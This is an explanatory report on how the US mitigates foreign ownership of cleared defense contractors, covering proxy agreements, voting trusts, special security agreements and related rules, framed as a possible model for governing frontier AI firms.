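# Foreign-ownership mitigation agreements at US defense contractors as a model for governing AI firms

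## How the United States clears defense firms with foreign owners

Some of the private companies that supply the United States government with military equipment and technical work have foreign owners. This is a problem when the work involves classified information, because whoever controls a company can ordinarily read its files, choose its managers and decide what it builds. American law lets the owner keep the shares and the profits if the company, and usually the owner too, accepts limits on the owner's control. Officials call this "mitigating" foreign ownership, or "negating" it in the strictest cases, and they usually do it through a mitigation agreement.

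These agreements also interest people who worry about who controls frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a controlling owner could use such a firm's models or secrets to cause harm. The United States has long used mitigation agreements to try to separate an owner's financial interest in a company from power over its sensitive work, and an AI firm would need the same separation.

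### Classified contracts and the facility clearance

The government classifies information when it determines that national security requires protecting it from unauthorized disclosure. The levels are confidential, secret and top secret. A classified contract is any contract, license, agreement or grant that a company cannot perform without access to classified information, even if its text is unclassified. The term also covers bidding and negotiation that require such access.

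A company first needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that the company, rather than an individual, may access classified information. According to a briefing by DCSA (2023), the clearance depends on who owns the company and on the authority of the people who run it, not on a building or site as the name suggests.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is part of the Department of Defense and was called the Defense Security Service until 2019. It works within the National Industrial Security Program, which a January 1993 executive order set up as a single system for protecting classified information in private hands. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supervise contractors under the program. DCSA clears and inspects companies for the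 Department of Defense and, according to DCSA, for other agencies under service agreements. The Government Accountability Office's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and more than 800 documented security violations.

The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government keeps current online as the eCFR. Contractors follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), at 32 CFR part 117. The agencies that supervise them follow a government-wide rule, *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, at 32 CFR 2004.34.

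A company cannot apply for its own clearance. Under the manual's section *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, published in the eCFR, a government customer or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show a real need for access. The company must be organized under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. A foreign parent therefore needs an American subsidiary to hold the clearance. The subsidiary's senior manager, security officer and official in charge of detecting insider threats all need personal clearances, which only US citizens can get.

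In the timetable that Kitzman (2025) set out for DCSA in *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI*, the company uploads its documents between days 10 and 20 and has until day 45 to submit its key managers for personal clearance. The company must also not be under foreign ownership, control or influence to a degree that would make clearance inconsistent with the national interest, and this condition takes longer to settle.

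### What counts as FOCI

Under the government-wide rule, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if two conditions are met. First, a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of a contract that requires such access. Second, the foreign interest can exercise that power, directly or indirectly, through shares, contracts or similar means, or through its ability to influence who sits on the board. The rule applies even if the foreign interest is not using the power.

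A company can come under FOCI without any foreign shareholders. For example, a foreign lender might have enough power if it can dictate terms to a struggling contractor. A small foreign shareholding that carries no such power does not amount to FOCI.

DCSA's guidance page, *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence*, applies the concept to any foreign interest, and the government-wide rule also uses the term "foreign interest". The manual instead describes the power as one that a "foreign government" exercises or could exercise. Taken literally, that wording would exclude a private foreign company acting on its own account, but the manual itself treats ownership by a foreign government as only one of eight factors.

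### From the first form to an agreement

Suppose a British engineering group wants to buy an American company that writes radar software and already holds a facility clearance. The manual requires the American company to notify DCSA when negotiations over the sale begin. The company must name the buyer, describe the type of transaction and propose a plan for dealing with the FOCI that the sale would create. It must also hand over the purchase, loan and shareholder agreements, along with its bylaws and other founding documents.

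The sale would change the company's earlier answers on the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), known as Standard Form 328, so it has to file the form again. Companies seeking a first clearance complete the same form. Its nine yes-or-no questions cover:

- foreign holdings of 5 percent or more in any class of the company's shares, and the company's own stakes of 10 percent or more in foreign businesses;
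- foreign citizens on the board or in management, and managers who also work for or represent foreign persons;
- any foreign power over board appointments or company decisions, "whether or not exercised";
- contracts, side letters and other arrangements with foreign persons, and debts to them;
- income, where one foreign source supplies 5 percent or more of the total, or all foreign sources together supply 15 percent;
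- anything else that could give a foreign person control or influence of the kind that matters.

A company that answers "yes" must supply supporting documents, but the answer does not disqualify it. For a foreign loan, the documents must show the collateral and any terms for converting the debt into shares. If large foreign institutions hold stock through nominees, the company must disclose whether any investor has tried, even unsuccessfully, to influence management appointments or strategy. Knowingly giving a false answer is a federal crime.

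The Department of Defense estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average. But at the March 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee, the industry member Jane Dinkel asked DCSA to narrow the question on foreign agreements because answering it takes companies months of internal work (NISPPAC 2026). Both claims could be true, since a small firm with no foreign business can answer "no" nine times, while a multinational's subsidiary may have thousands of foreign suppliers and customers. Outsiders cannot check because most companies' answers are not public. The government promises to invoke the exemptions in freedom-of-information law for forms submitted in confidence.

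DCSA then weighs the eight factors together. It checks for a record of espionage against American targets, for enforcement actions against the company over unauthorized technology transfers, and for how well those involved have complied with American laws and contracts. It considers how sensitive the information is and traces the foreign stake through every layer of parent companies. It also considers any security agreements between the United States and the owner's government, and whether a foreign government owns or controls any part of the business. The eighth factor covers any other sign that foreigners could control or influence the company. The British group would presumably do better on these factors than a state-owned buyer from a country with no security agreement.

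The manual's list of factors does not indicate which matter most or how officials should identify them, as Neenan (2024) pointed out in *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence*, written for the Congressional Research Service. Two officials could apply the list to the same buyer and reach different conclusions, and an outsider could not determine from the published rules which of them was wrong.

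If DCSA finds FOCI, it negotiates a plan with the company. If the problem is something other than ownership, the plan might change or end a loan, reduce the company's dependence on foreign income, or put the classified work in a separate unit. If the problem is ownership, as with the British purchase, they use the five instruments described below.

A new applicant under FOCI gets no access to classified information until protective measures are in place. The radar company already has a clearance and may keep it while it negotiates in good faith, as long as DCSA sees no sign of danger to classified information. DCSA can also invalidate the clearance during the talks, in which case the company cannot bid for or receive new classified contracts and can continue its existing ones only if the government customer agrees.

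If the talks fail, DCSA must invalidate the company's clearance. If no measure could remove the possibility of unauthorized access or harm to the contracts, DCSA revokes the clearance altogether, and the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as DCSA instructs. A company can appeal a finding of FOCI, but the threat of losing its clearance gives DCSA strong leverage over a business that depends on classified work.

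If a company cannot or will not accept any mitigation, a government customer can still, in exceptional circumstances, request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract. The customer must show that access to classified information is essential to the work and, under the government-wide rule, accept the risk of leaving the company's foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) unmitigated.

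### The five instruments

The instruments run from a formal declaration by the board to a transfer of the shares themselves.

| Instrument | Foreign owner's position | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Minority stake, no right to a board seat | The board certifies that the shareholder will have no access to classified information |
| Security control agreement (SCA) | Right to board representation, but no control | At least one outside director, a cleared US citizen without ties to the company or its owner, joins the board |
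| Special security agreement (SSA) | Ownership or effective control | The owner keeps seats on the board, but outside directors outnumber its representatives |
| Proxy agreement | Ownership or effective control | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares and govern the company |
| Voting trust | Ownership or effective control | Legal title to the shares passes to cleared US trustees, who vote them |

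*DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023) describes the SCA as suited to a minority stake "sufficient to control" the company. Both regulations, which are the better guide, instead reserve it for companies that remain under American control.

The last three instruments all suit an owner with effective control, but they differ in how much control the owner gives up and what information the company may then see. An SSA leaves the owner a direct voice in the business, but the company generally needs a further government finding, called a national interest determination, before it can have proscribed information, the most sensitive classes of secrets. Proxy agreements and voting trusts give the owner almost no say and put no such limit on the company's access. DCSA can also combine instruments or add written plans for matters such as shared computer networks and neighboring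 offices.

### How CFIUS review differs

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury Department, reviews deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business, whether or not the business is involved in defense. It also reviews certain smaller investments and property purchases. DCSA reviews companies that hold or seek a clearance, and its oversight continues for as long as the clearance does, so a new foreign loan can reopen the question of FOCI years after a sale.

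Like FOCI, control under the CFIUS rules is a power "direct or indirect, whether or not exercised", according to the eCFR's *Control*. FOCI also requires possible harm to classified information or classified contracts.

The purchase of the radar company could go through the DCSA and CFIUS reviews at the same time. The reviews follow different timetables, and clearing one does not clear the other. If DCSA and the parties cannot agree on the main terms of a mitigation plan, DCSA may recommend that CFIUS open a full investigation. On May 7, 2026, the Department of Defense proposed a rule that would extend FOCI review beyond classified contracts, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense contractors must disclose thy owner*.

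### Two tests of an agreement

The definition of FOCI names two harms, and the government-wide rule requires every mitigation measure to guard against both. An agreement can therefore be tested on whether it keeps secrets from the owner and whether it prevents the owner from steering the work.

An agreement can pass one test and fail the other. The British group might never see any classified code but still ruin the radar program by moving its best engineers elsewhere. Or it might not interfere with the managers at all, while its technicians read everything on a shared network.

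The law gives more weight to keeping secrets from a foreign owner than to keeping the owner from steering the company. Once DCSA has found FOCI, the manual makes the protection of classified information the "primary consideration". It covers steering only when it harms the performance of classified contracts. An owner who fulfills every current contract but refuses to fund research for the next generation of radar may have broken no rule, even though that decision matters a good deal to the Pentagon. Compliance with the regulations is therefore better evidence that an agreement has protected secrets than that it has prevented the owner from steering the work.

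## Proxy agreements and voting trusts

Suppose the British group buys all of the radar company and DCSA will accept nothing weaker than a proxy agreement. Cleared Americans called proxy holders then vote the group's shares and govern the company. The standard terms are in DCSA's template, *Proxy Agreement*. The parties are the foreign group, any holding companies between it and the American firm, the firm itself, the proxy holders and the Department of Defense. The agreement takes effect only when the department signs.

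The owner promises not to seek classified or export-controlled information without authorization, and not to try to control the company's classified work. Most of the other clauses remove the owner's means of breaking that promise.

### Choosing the proxy holders

A company needs at least three proxy holders. The foreign owner nominates the first group, and DCSA must approve each appointment before it takes effect. Nominees must be US citizens who live in the United States and are eligible for a security clearance. They must also have had no previous contractual, financial or employment ties to the company, the owner or the owner's other businesses.

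An owner can therefore choose people it expects to be sympathetic, as long as they have no prior ties to it. According to FindLaw's *Foreign Acquisitions of Defense Contractors*, an older guide for buyers, most of those chosen are retired military officers or civilian defense officials.

The Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, somewhat broadened the skills it wanted from trustees, proxy holders and outside directors. Its *Guidelines for Trustees, Proxy Holders and Outside Directors* (2009), a handbook for nominees, dealt almost entirely with security duties and strongly discouraged anyone from holding more than three such board seats. Its *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) asked for business skill as well. The agency warned that a board made up only of security experts might enforce the agreement perfectly while the business failed,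 so that the owner lost its investment and the government lost a supplier. It planned to judge each nominee against the skills of the whole board and to reject anyone already on more than three other boards unless there was good cause.

In 2018 the agency could also approve a nominee with an old or remote connection to the company. The current manual, in the eCFR, has no such exception, although serving as a proxy holder at the same company does not count as a prior tie.

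### Pay, removal and replacement

The company pays the proxy holders, but they negotiate the amount with the owner. Under DCSA's template, the terms stay fixed while they serve, so the owner cannot raise or cut their pay in response to a vote. The owner and the company must also cover claims against the proxy holders, except those arising from a proxy holder's gross negligence or willful misconduct.

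Those are also the only grounds on which the owner can remove a proxy holder on its own initiative, and it must give DCSA at least 20 days' notice. With DCSA's consent, it can also remove one who has violated the agreement, which includes being unable to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests. The owner cannot dismiss proxy holders merely because it dislikes their strategy. DCSA can separately withdraw its approval of a proxy holder, a power the Defense Security Service meant to use only when someone could no longer do the job effectively.

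When a proxy holder's seat becomes vacant, the remaining proxy holders nominate the successor. The owner may not nominate or suggest anyone. It can veto a nominee without giving a reason, but 20 days of silence counts as acceptance. After three vetoes in a row, the third nominee takes the seat if DCSA approves, unless the owner appeals to DCSA for reasonable cause. If all the seats become vacant at once, the chair of the board exercises the proxy holders' powers for up to 30 days while the owner appoints two replacements, who then nominate the third proxy holder.

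These rules may still leave the owner some influence over the proxy holders. Proxy holders usually serve five years, or as long as the agreement lasts, and then need a new nomination. The template does not specify whether the owner chooses the nominees again when a new agreement replaces the old one. If the owner does, a proxy holder who wants another term has a reason to please the owner, and may be negotiating pay with it at about the same time.

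### Who controls the company

The proxy holders vote the shares in their "sole and absolute discretion", as if they owned them. They all sit on the board, where the foreign owner has no representatives, and they can appoint or remove any other director. They must meet in the United States at least four times a year, and each has one vote. Even without a good excuse for absence, a proxy holder need attend only half of the meetings.

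If the proxy holders think a message from the owner is an attempt at forbidden influence, they must report it to DCSA immediately. They must also put the American national interest first, and serve the company and its shareholders where that is compatible with the national interest. The Defense Security Service described this as serving "multiple masters". The later discussion of directors covers whether it displaces a director's ordinary legal duties.

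The owner still has the final word on a short list of decisions. Under DCSA's template, the proxy holders need its written approval to:

- sell or otherwise dispose of the company's capital assets or business;
- mortgage or pledge company assets, unless the money is for working capital or capital improvements;
- merge, consolidate, reorganize or dissolve the company;
- file for bankruptcy.

If the proxy holders do any of these things without approval, the act is void. The owner can also request an action on the list in writing, and the proxy holders must then take whatever steps are necessary to recommend, authorize or approve it. They consult the owner first, so that it has enough information to comply with American law.

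Read literally, the clause would let a foreign owner require the proxy holders to approve closing the radar company. It has no exception for a closure that would hurt the Department of Defense. The proxy holders could cite their duty to put the national interest first, but the text does not show whether that argument would win. The department would decide the dispute, because the template makes it the final interpreter of the agreement.

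The owner can also sell or pledge its shares, as long as it informs DCSA in writing before signing a sale agreement. The proxy holders hold the share certificates but cannot sell the shares. Any cash dividends go to the owner. Dividends are not on the list of reserved decisions, so it seems the owner is entitled to whatever profits the board distributes but cannot require the board to distribute any.

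### What the owner learns

The proxy holders must meet the owner once a year. They can meet more often if all of them agree, or at any time if the agenda covers only the reserved decisions. DCSA approves the agenda in advance, and the proxy holders keep minutes for it to inspect. The owner may make nonbinding suggestions. The owner also attends the annual review with DCSA. Other contact is governed by approval and recording rules (see the section on day-to-day separation).

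The company may send the owner data on its financial condition and operations, in a format that DCSA accepts. The owner can submit written questions about these reports, and the company must answer in writing through the proxy holders. An independent auditor chosen by the proxy holders examines the company's books each year. The owner receives the audit report after the proxy holders have removed anything the owner is not allowed to see.

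FindLaw warned foreign buyers to expect little beyond basic financial data under these arrangements. A parent company could probably tell from such data that profits had fallen, but might not learn that a classified program was the reason. Without that information, the parent would also find it harder to judge whether to sell a division, even though that decision belongs to the parent.

### A business that can stand alone

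Before approving a proxy agreement, the government must be satisfied that the company is financially self-reliant, commercially viable, and separate enough from the owner's other businesses. Otherwise, the owner might still be able to control the company without voting its shares. If the owner were the company's main customer, only lender and payroll system supplier, for example, it could force the company to comply by threatening to withdraw.

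The rules do not specify how much capital or outside revenue a company needs to meet the independence requirement. They allow some dealings with the owner. The proxy holders can approve a contract with one of the owner's businesses by majority vote, and DCSA can approve plans to share staff or services. In the table that accompanies DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, the independence requirement applies to proxy agreements and voting trusts but not to special security agreements (SSAs).

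Because the American company must remain able to operate without its foreign owner, proxy agreements are unattractive to a buyer that hoped to combine the company with its own operations. The British group could not simply merge the two engineering departments or put both on one computer system.

### Three decisions at one company

A year later, the radar company might be wholly British-owned and under a proxy agreement on the template's terms. It might want to replace its chief executive, enter a new market and sell a division.

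The proxy holders decide who serves as chief executive, through the board they control. The British group can offer an opinion at the annual meeting, but if it keeps pressing its view, the proxy holders have to consider whether to report the pressure to DCSA. The new chief executive must be a US citizen with a security clearance, and the company has to explain the change in its annual report to DCSA.

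Suppose the company wants to sell weather radar to airports. The proxy holders decide this too, even if the British group already sells to airports and does not want a competitor. The company needs the group's approval only if it enters the market by a route on the reserved list, such as a merger. It would probably also need approval for a loan secured on its assets to buy another firm, since that is neither working capital nor an obvious capital improvement.

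The British group decides whether to sell the division. The proxy holders cannot sell it without the group's written approval, and they must cooperate if the group asks for the sale. DCSA needs written notice before anyone signs. A foreign buyer would also have to deal with the division's clearance and possibly with a CFIUS review.

The division's size might matter because DCSA's summary reserves to the owner the sale of the company's assets "or a substantial part", while the template covers any disposal of "capital assets or business". The sale of a small division might therefore be covered by the template's wording but not the summary's. The signed agreement would govern, and the Department of Defense would interpret it.

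These answers give the British group more leverage than its absence from the board suggests. The group cannot dismiss a chief executive who refuses to cut a research program, but it can try to sell the division that runs the program, and the chief executive would presumably know that. A proxy agreement therefore limits the owner's role in ordinary management more than its power over the company's future.

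### How a voting trust differs

The British group would give the trustees legal title to its shares under a voting trust, but would keep title under a proxy agreement, with a notice of the restriction printed on its share certificates. DCSA treats the two arrangements as otherwise "substantially identical". Under both, three US citizens with security clearances serve as trustees or proxy holders and must sit on the board. Both also require the business to operate independently and leave the same kinds of decisions to the owner.

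Voting trusts have largely fallen out of use. The regulations do not explain why, but the reason may be that an owner gives up more by transferring title than it would under a proxy agreement, and its company gains no additional access.

### Why these firms need no national interest determination

Companies under an SSA need this extra finding because the foreign owner still has representatives on the board, whereas it has none under a proxy agreement or voting trust. The government-wide rule in the eCFR states that both instruments "can effectively negate foreign ownership and control" and therefore places no extra restriction on the company's access.

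The rule applies the same reasoning to owners that are foreign governments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), since replaced, linked this point to a statute that bars companies controlled by a foreign government from receiving certain contracts. It also listed proxy agreements and voting trusts among the alternatives when a government customer refused to issue a determination for a company that had proposed an SSA.

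The exemption rests on a judgment by the officials who wrote the rule, and the rule cites no record of how such companies have behaved. DCSA may still reject a proposed agreement, and the head of any agency may still deny a company access to that agency's information.

### Ending or breaking an agreement

An agreement on DCSA's template runs for five years and then continues in 30-day periods until the parties sign a replacement or DCSA ends it. Only DCSA can terminate the agreement, and it may do so if the owner sells to a buyer free of FOCI, if the company no longer needs a clearance, or after a serious breach. The owner and the company can ask for termination at any time. One clause leaves the decision to DCSA's sole discretion, but another allows the department to refuse only when national security requires the agreement to continue.

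After a material breach, the government can move the company's classified contracts to a competitor at the company's expense, cancel them, revoke the company's clearance or bar it from all federal contracts. These penalties fall on the company even if the owner caused the breach. They hurt the owner by lowering the value of its shares, and prosecutors can also pursue the owner directly if it has committed a crime. But the government might hesitate to impose these penalties on the only supplier of an important radar.

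### Template and signed agreement

The public rarely sees the versions of these terms that companies sign. Under the 2014 rule, the Defense Security Service could adjust "non-substantive provisions" for a particular company without approval from the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, but it had to report the change. DCSA now tells companies that their agreements will differ from the templates because it may tailor them to each business.

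A clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Appointment of Proxy Holders Sample Clauses* suggests that the differences can be important. Under the clause, Leonardo US, part of the Italian defense group Leonardo, appoints proxy holders for staggered terms after consulting its parent. Staggered terms imply regular new appointments, so the owner's side would apparently keep choosing proxy holders after the first group. Under the template, the remaining proxy holders choose new ones, and the owner has only a veto.

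The radar company's actual agreement could therefore change the answer to any of the three questions above. Even if it matched the template word for word, it would not show whether the proxy holders ever overruled the British group, or whether they learned what the group wanted and did it without being asked.

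## Special security agreements and lighter measures

A British group that wants to help run the radar company will ask DCSA for a special security agreement (SSA) instead of a proxy agreement. Under an SSA, the owner votes its own shares and puts its representatives on the board, where cleared Americans monitor their decisions.

### Who sits on the board

An SSA board has outside directors, inside directors, who represent the owner, and officer directors, who are cleared senior managers such as the chief executive. The owner nominates both the inside and the outside directors, but DCSA vets only the outside directors, as the lawyer Antonia Tzinova explains in *FOCI Mitigation* (2024), a podcast from the law firm Holland & Knight. She estimates that 170 to 176 companies have agreements requiring outside directors or proxy holders.

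The Department of Defense's procedures for its own officials, issued in 2014 and last amended in 2021, require outside directors to outnumber inside directors. DCSA can also require outside directors to form a majority of the whole board if the company's classified work is risky enough. The government-wide rule in the eCFR is weaker and only prevents the owner from having a majority.

Older agreements could be looser. Law Insider's *Special Security Agreement* (2007) reproduces one signed by SFA, a Maryland defense contractor with an ultimate parent in Luxembourg. The agreement allowed as many inside directors as outside and officer directors combined. With three outside directors and two officers, the owner could have had five seats, while the present rule would allow two.

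According to DCSA, a typical board has three outside directors, one or two officers, and one or two inside directors. The outside directors' voting power depends on the mix. The table assumes that everyone attends and that a simple majority decides.

| Board size | Outside | Officers | Inside | What the outside directors can do by voting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Pass or block a motion |
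| 6 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 1 | Block a motion, but not pass one |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither pass nor block a motion |

### A budget vote on a board of seven

Suppose the radar company has three outside directors, two inside directors from the British group, and its chief executive and chief engineer as officer directors. The group wants to cut spending on the next generation of radar by a third. If both officers side with the two inside directors, the cut passes four to three, even though every outside director opposes it.

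The officers may have a reason to side with the owner. SFA's agreement let its British parent remove any director for any reason that state law and the company's rules allowed, and gave special protection only to outside directors. The parent could therefore take away the chief executive's board seat without asking the government, although the board would normally decide whether to dismiss the chief executive as a manager.

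The outside directors have a stronger position if the cut would damage an existing classified contract. The owner has promised not to influence the performance of such contracts, so the outside directors can take the matter to the government security committee, where they would have three of the five votes and inside directors have no seat. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the directors treat the cut as ordinary business or as a threat to classified work. Research that no current contract requires would probably count as ordinary business.

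The owner may also be able to stall the board. Under SFA's agreement, the board could act only if a majority of directors attended, including at least one inside and one outside director. If both inside directors of the radar company stayed away, its board could not adopt a budget. The outside directors could also stall the board by staying away. The security committee could still meet without an inside director.

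### What inside directors may not see or decide

Inside directors cannot hold a clearance in that role, even if they are American. In Law Insider's 2007 agreement, the board had to pass a resolution excluding them from classified information. A second resolution excluded the owner's other companies, and their directors and employees, from classified information and export-controlled technical data, except where American law permitted sharing it. The board needed the government's approval to repeal the second resolution.

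An inside director could not chair SFA's board. The parties agreed that cleared US residents should manage the company's classified contracts and its defense and technology security. According to Tzinova, outside directors' oversight of classified contracts includes hiring and staffing.

Inside directors otherwise have the same powers as other directors. They can read the budget, hear the debate on strategy and vote on both. This could expose some information indirectly. For example, an inside director who notices that spending on antennas has doubled might guess at a program that no one is allowed to describe to them.

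### What the owner can still do

The British group can propose a budget or a strategy, argue for it in the boardroom and vote for it, none of which it can do under a proxy agreement. It may also be able to veto more decisions. SFA needed its parent's written approval for mergers, asset sales and bankruptcy, as under a proxy agreement, and also for buying assets outside the ordinary course of business. An SSA owner might therefore be able to block an acquisition that proxy holders could approve themselves.

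The evidence on executive pay is less consistent. According to Holland & Knight, outside directors and proxy holders decide pay for everyone at the company, including senior officers. But SFA's compensation committee could not meet without at least one inside director, which implies that the owner took part. An owner represented on that committee could press for bonuses that reward short-term profit over research.

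Outside directors, like proxy holders, negotiate their pay with the owner in advance. Tzinova says the terms may include raises that depend on business targets. If the target is profit, an outside director would gain personally from the cuts the owner wants.

The owner also has more power over outside directors than over proxy holders. SFA's parent could fill board vacancies, though the government had to approve new outside directors. It could remove an outside director on any ground state law allowed, if the government did not object and had approved a successor. If it considered removal necessary to prevent "actual or possible damage" to the company, it could act immediately while notifying the government. Tzinova describes current practice as stricter, saying that removal is only for cause and immediate removal is very rare. Under the standard proxy agreement, an owner acting alone must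 show gross negligence or willful misconduct to remove a proxy holder.

### Lighter measures for smaller stakes

A security control agreement (SCA) suits an investor that has board representation but does not control the company. DCSA's example is a Danish corporation with 25 percent of the voting stock and a right to appoint directors. The percentage is only illustrative. If the other shares were so scattered that the Danish corporation controlled the company in practice, an SSA would fit better.

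An SCA requires a government security committee, as an SSA does, but only one outside director unless DCSA asks for more. Law Insider's *Security Control Agreement* also requires at least as many outside directors as inside directors, so a company whose foreign investor holds two seats would need at least two outside directors. An SCA does not limit the classified information the company may receive, because the foreign investor does not control the company.

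A company can move from one instrument to another as its ownership changes. One company in the same Luxembourg group as SFA had operated under an SSA, and the group had held about 88 percent of its shares. The company listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2009 and signed an SCA in September 2010 (Law Insider, 2010), presumably because the group no longer had effective control.

A board resolution is enough when a foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat, as with the British citizen who owns 10 percent of the stock in DCSA's example. In the resolution, the board identifies the foreign shareholders and the size of their stakes, rules out their access to classified information, and certifies that they will not hold positions from which they could influence classified work. Every director and principal manager receives a copy of the resolution. The company does not have to appoint an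 outside director or set up a security committee.

According to ISI's *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, DCSA's most common FOCI measure is now the special board resolution, a stricter form of board resolution, and DCSA increasingly adds a quality management plan to it. This claim comes from a vendor rather than an official count.

These triggers guide DCSA but do not bind it. The Department of Defense's procedures let DCSA reject or change any plan a company proposes. It can also refuse a clearance if nobody can establish the identity of a foreign investor with a stake of 5 percent or more, as might happen with a hedge fund.

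### National interest determinations

The Department of Defense lists five classes of proscribed information, which an SSA company cannot normally see without a national interest determination:

- top secret information;
- communications security material, which protects government messages, apart from certain encryption equipment without classified keys;
- restricted data, a class of nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act defines;
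- information in special access programs, which have tighter controls than ordinary classified work;
- sensitive compartmented information, a category that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence controls.

The eCFR sets out the current procedure. If the radar company needed both top secret information and communications security material, it would work as follows:

1. The government customer tells DCSA that the contract requires the information, and DCSA proposes an SSA to deal with the company's foreign owner.
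2. DCSA decides whether giving the company access under an SSA would be consistent with national security.
3. DCSA sends the customer's justification to the National Security Agency and asks it to agree to the release of communications security material. It would ask the Department of Energy about restricted data and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence about sensitive compartmented information.
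4. The agency agrees or refuses in writing within 30 days. If it needs more information, it asks within that period and then reports to DCSA every 30 days until it decides.
5. DCSA tells the company the result. The company can start using one class of information while it waits for a decision on another.

The rule does not require another agency's agreement for top secret information, so if the National Security Agency refused, the radar company could still receive top secret information but not communications security material, unless the agency's reasons for refusing led DCSA to reconsider the whole clearance. If DCSA itself could not make a favorable determination, it would have to consider another instrument, such as a proxy agreement, or reassess the company's eligibility.

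An agency can approve one contract, a whole program or all future access to its class of information. The company does not need new approval to renew a contract or the SSA on the same terms. DCSA must reconsider the company's access if the foreign ownership changes materially, a new threat emerges or the company's security record falls below satisfactory.

The Department of Defense's procedures describe an older system in which the customer, rather than DCSA, makes the determination. The 2021 amendment only renumbered the document and updated its references, so the older text probably remains only because no one revised it. The government-wide rule is the better guide to who decides now.

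Under the older system, officials had 30 days to notify the customer, the customer had 30 days to act, and any other agency had another 30, so a determination should have taken about three months at most. The procedures required a monthly report on overdue cases, which suggests that officials expected delays. Those reports went to two Pentagon offices and not to the public, and the deadlines alone don't show how long companies waited. Government auditors examined the delays (see the section on audits).

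Companies disliked the process. When the government revised the rule, it received seven sets of comments from companies, industry groups and law firms. Most dealt with the determinations, and the commenters "strongly recommended" abolishing them, the Information Security Oversight Office reported in the Federal Register. The commenters had a commercial interest in faster access, but the congressional negotiators' report on the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, reproduced in Wifcon's *Removal of national interest determination requirements for certain entities*, also called the determinations "a particularly urgent problem". Mondaq's *Defense authorization bill repeals NID requirement* said earlier attempts to streamline them had had little success.

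### The exemption for allied owners

Section 842 of that act exempted certain companies from the requirement starting October 1, 2020. The provision still appears in the U.S. Code's *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government* as published in August 2025. To qualify, a company must be a subsidiary in the United States, be subject to the FOCI rules and operate under an SSA. Its ultimate parent and every intermediate parent must also be in a country that belongs to the national technology and industrial base. By 2023, the statutory definition of that base covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

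The British group would qualify if it owned the radar company directly or through an American holding company, but not if it had bought the company through a Dutch holding company to save tax. SFA would not have qualified either, because its chain of parents ran through Luxembourg and Hungary. Companies with Italian, French, German or Japanese parents still need determinations, even though those countries are American allies.

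The statute sets conditions for the exemption but does not name firms. BAE Systems' *United States Suppliers* says that BAE Systems Inc. operates under an SSA with a British parent, so the company appears to qualify, as long as any intermediate parents are also in covered countries. The eCFR's procedure for determinations, as it stood in June 2026, does not mention the exemption, so anyone reading only that procedure would think British-owned companies still needed a determination.

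Section 842 covers all five classes of proscribed information, so these companies also no longer need the agreement of the intelligence and nuclear agencies. The companies still need a clearance, an SSA and a contract that requires the information.

Section 1712 of the previous year's act is broader. It lets the Secretary of Defense, with the Secretary of State's agreement, exempt particular allied-owned organizations from other FOCI requirements as well. The Secretary must first find that an exemption would improve collaboration, serve national security and not increase the risk of disclosure. Congress must receive notice before the exemption takes effect. Section 842, by contrast, applies automatically to every company that meets its conditions.

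### The bar on government-controlled companies

A separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 4874, prohibits the Department of Defense from awarding a contract to a company controlled by a foreign government if the work requires access to proscribed information. The same rule applies to Department of Energy contracts under national security programs. Congress passed the statute in 1992, after a French state-owned company tried to buy an American missile maker.

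The U.S. Code provides two kinds of waiver. The secretary of the department concerned can waive the bar for any contract by determining that the waiver is "essential to the national security interests of the United States". The statute does not require notice to Congress for this waiver. For environmental cleanup at a Defense or Energy Department site, the secretary can waive the bar by finding only that the waiver would advance the cleanup without harming national security, but the foreign government must be one with which the department may exchange restricted data, and Congress must have 45 days' notice. The statute also exempts companies that a foreign government owned before October 23, 1992, if that government does not control them.

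A company controlled by a foreign government needs a waiver to receive proscribed information under an SSA, and its customer must request one from the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security. If the under secretary refuses, the company can offer to accept a proxy agreement or voting trust, or go without the information. The Department of Defense requires no waiver for a company under either of those instruments, although the statute does not mention them.

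Section 842 does not lift this bar. If the Canadian government controlled a cleared American company under an SSA, the company would need no national interest determination but would still need a waiver. The department's procedures tell the customer to attach the proposed determination to its waiver request, but for an exempt company there would be no determination to attach. The procedures apparently predate the exemption and do not specify what the customer should send instead.

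### Comparing an SSA with a proxy agreement

An SSA protects secrets somewhat less well than a proxy agreement, mainly because the owner's representatives attend board meetings, see budgets and work regularly with people who know the classified details. The business also doesn't have to be able to operate independently of its owner, so there may be more shared systems and staff to monitor.

The two agreements differ much more in how far they let the owner steer the company. Under a proxy agreement, the British group can press for less radar research only through its annual meeting, written questions and power to sell. Under an SSA, it can put a cut on the agenda and may win the vote with the officers' support. Outside directors can protect existing classified contracts, but they have a weaker basis for insisting on research that the government has not yet ordered.

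In return, the company can draw on its owner's knowledge. The British group's directors might know of a better manufacturing method, warn against a bad acquisition or persuade the group to pay for a new factory. An owner that can defend its investment in the boardroom may also be willing to invest more. The government gains if the owner's involvement leads to better or cheaper equipment, but the terms of an SSA don't show how often that happens.

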